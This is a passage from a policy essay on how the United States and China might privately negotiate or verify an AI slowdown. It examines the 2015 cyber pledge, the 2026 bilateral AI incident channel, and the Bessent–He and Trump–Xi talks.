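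The case supports the idea that a mutual promise makes it easier to yield. It is less encouraging about verifying an AI slowdown, because commercial spying has victims who look for evidence of it. Companies search their own networks for intruders, and their findings let the United States judge Chinese behaviour without sending anyone to China. If a laboratory continues an AI experiment that was supposed to have stopped, nobody outside it finds the traces. The pledge also did not cover spying for national security, so even with the victims' evidence, the two governments could disagree about whether a theft was for commercial advantage.

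The mutual form also required little of Washington, which said that it did not steal secrets for American companies anyway. A mutual AI slowdown would require more of the coercer, which would have to slow its own AI development along with its rival's. *Against racing to AGI* makes the same point about mutual deterrence. A coercer that wants to stay ahead might therefore prefer a one-sided concession, even though the target would find that much harder to accept.

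### The US–China channel

Washington and Beijing have begun to set up a private route for such messages. In September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting new guardrails on AI, his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York for what China's commerce ministry called the two countries' first dialogue on AI. According to Roytburg, the Americans proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. On 25 September the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

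The American text calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese text calls it AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Each government could thus describe the same arrangement to its own public in its own terms, which would also be useful when making a concession.

Officials have left most details of the channel unspecified. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had not given a starting date or specified which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would disclose. In mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), officials still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy,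 told VOA that the channel would probably need dedicated technical staff, and that a likely reason for an alert would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country.

A state could use such a channel to share the facts behind a demand. If Chinese officials found an American company's AI agents inside a power utility's network, they could tell Washington and ask it to have the company stop the training run responsible. The company could then announce a safety pause, and that explanation would be partly true. Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing that the run had stopped, though Beijing would still have to take its word.

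The channel is poorly suited to carrying the threat itself. Technical staff could read the message, so more people might leak it, and these staff have no authority to promise that their government will do nothing further. A government that received threats after reporting its own accidents would also stop reporting accidents. Triolo expects the channel's durability to depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information.

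The dialogue between Bessent and He suits a private demand better. Both men can speak for their leaders, and they already meet about trade, so another meeting would attract little attention. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two countries need a habit of talking. Such a habit would also make an unusual message less conspicuous. Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Experts who visited a laboratory for that purpose might also be able to check whether a project had stopped.

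Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any major military decision that used AI. No written statement released after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Like the 2015 pledge, it applies to both sides and requires neither to admit anything. It stayed private for only about a day because Bessent wanted to present it as one of the trip's main achievements. He might be tempted to reveal a secret Chinese concession for the same reason.

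Trump said on his return that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He gave no details, but either leader now has a more respectable way to slow down than he had in September. Trump could present a limit on American companies as his own agreement with Xi, and Xi could describe a limit on Chinese companies as joint management of a shared risk.

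American policy on chips makes it harder to reassure China. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Bessent's department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Bessent also said that American laboratories had to keep their lead over China, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese leaders who considered slowing an AI project at his request could reasonably expect further restrictions whatever they did. But hardliners who don't know about a deal can wreck it later, as the Americans feared with Libya. An assurance from one of the officials behind the restrictions would reduce that danger.

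Published accounts of the 2026 talks describe no private threat by either government to make the other stop or slow an AI programme. Most of the recorded pressure is public. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported, for example, that China's commerce ministry openly threatened countermeasures to the new chip rules. The lack of a documented private threat is weak evidence that nobody has made one, because a government that had quietly complied would have good reason to call the result a safety pause.
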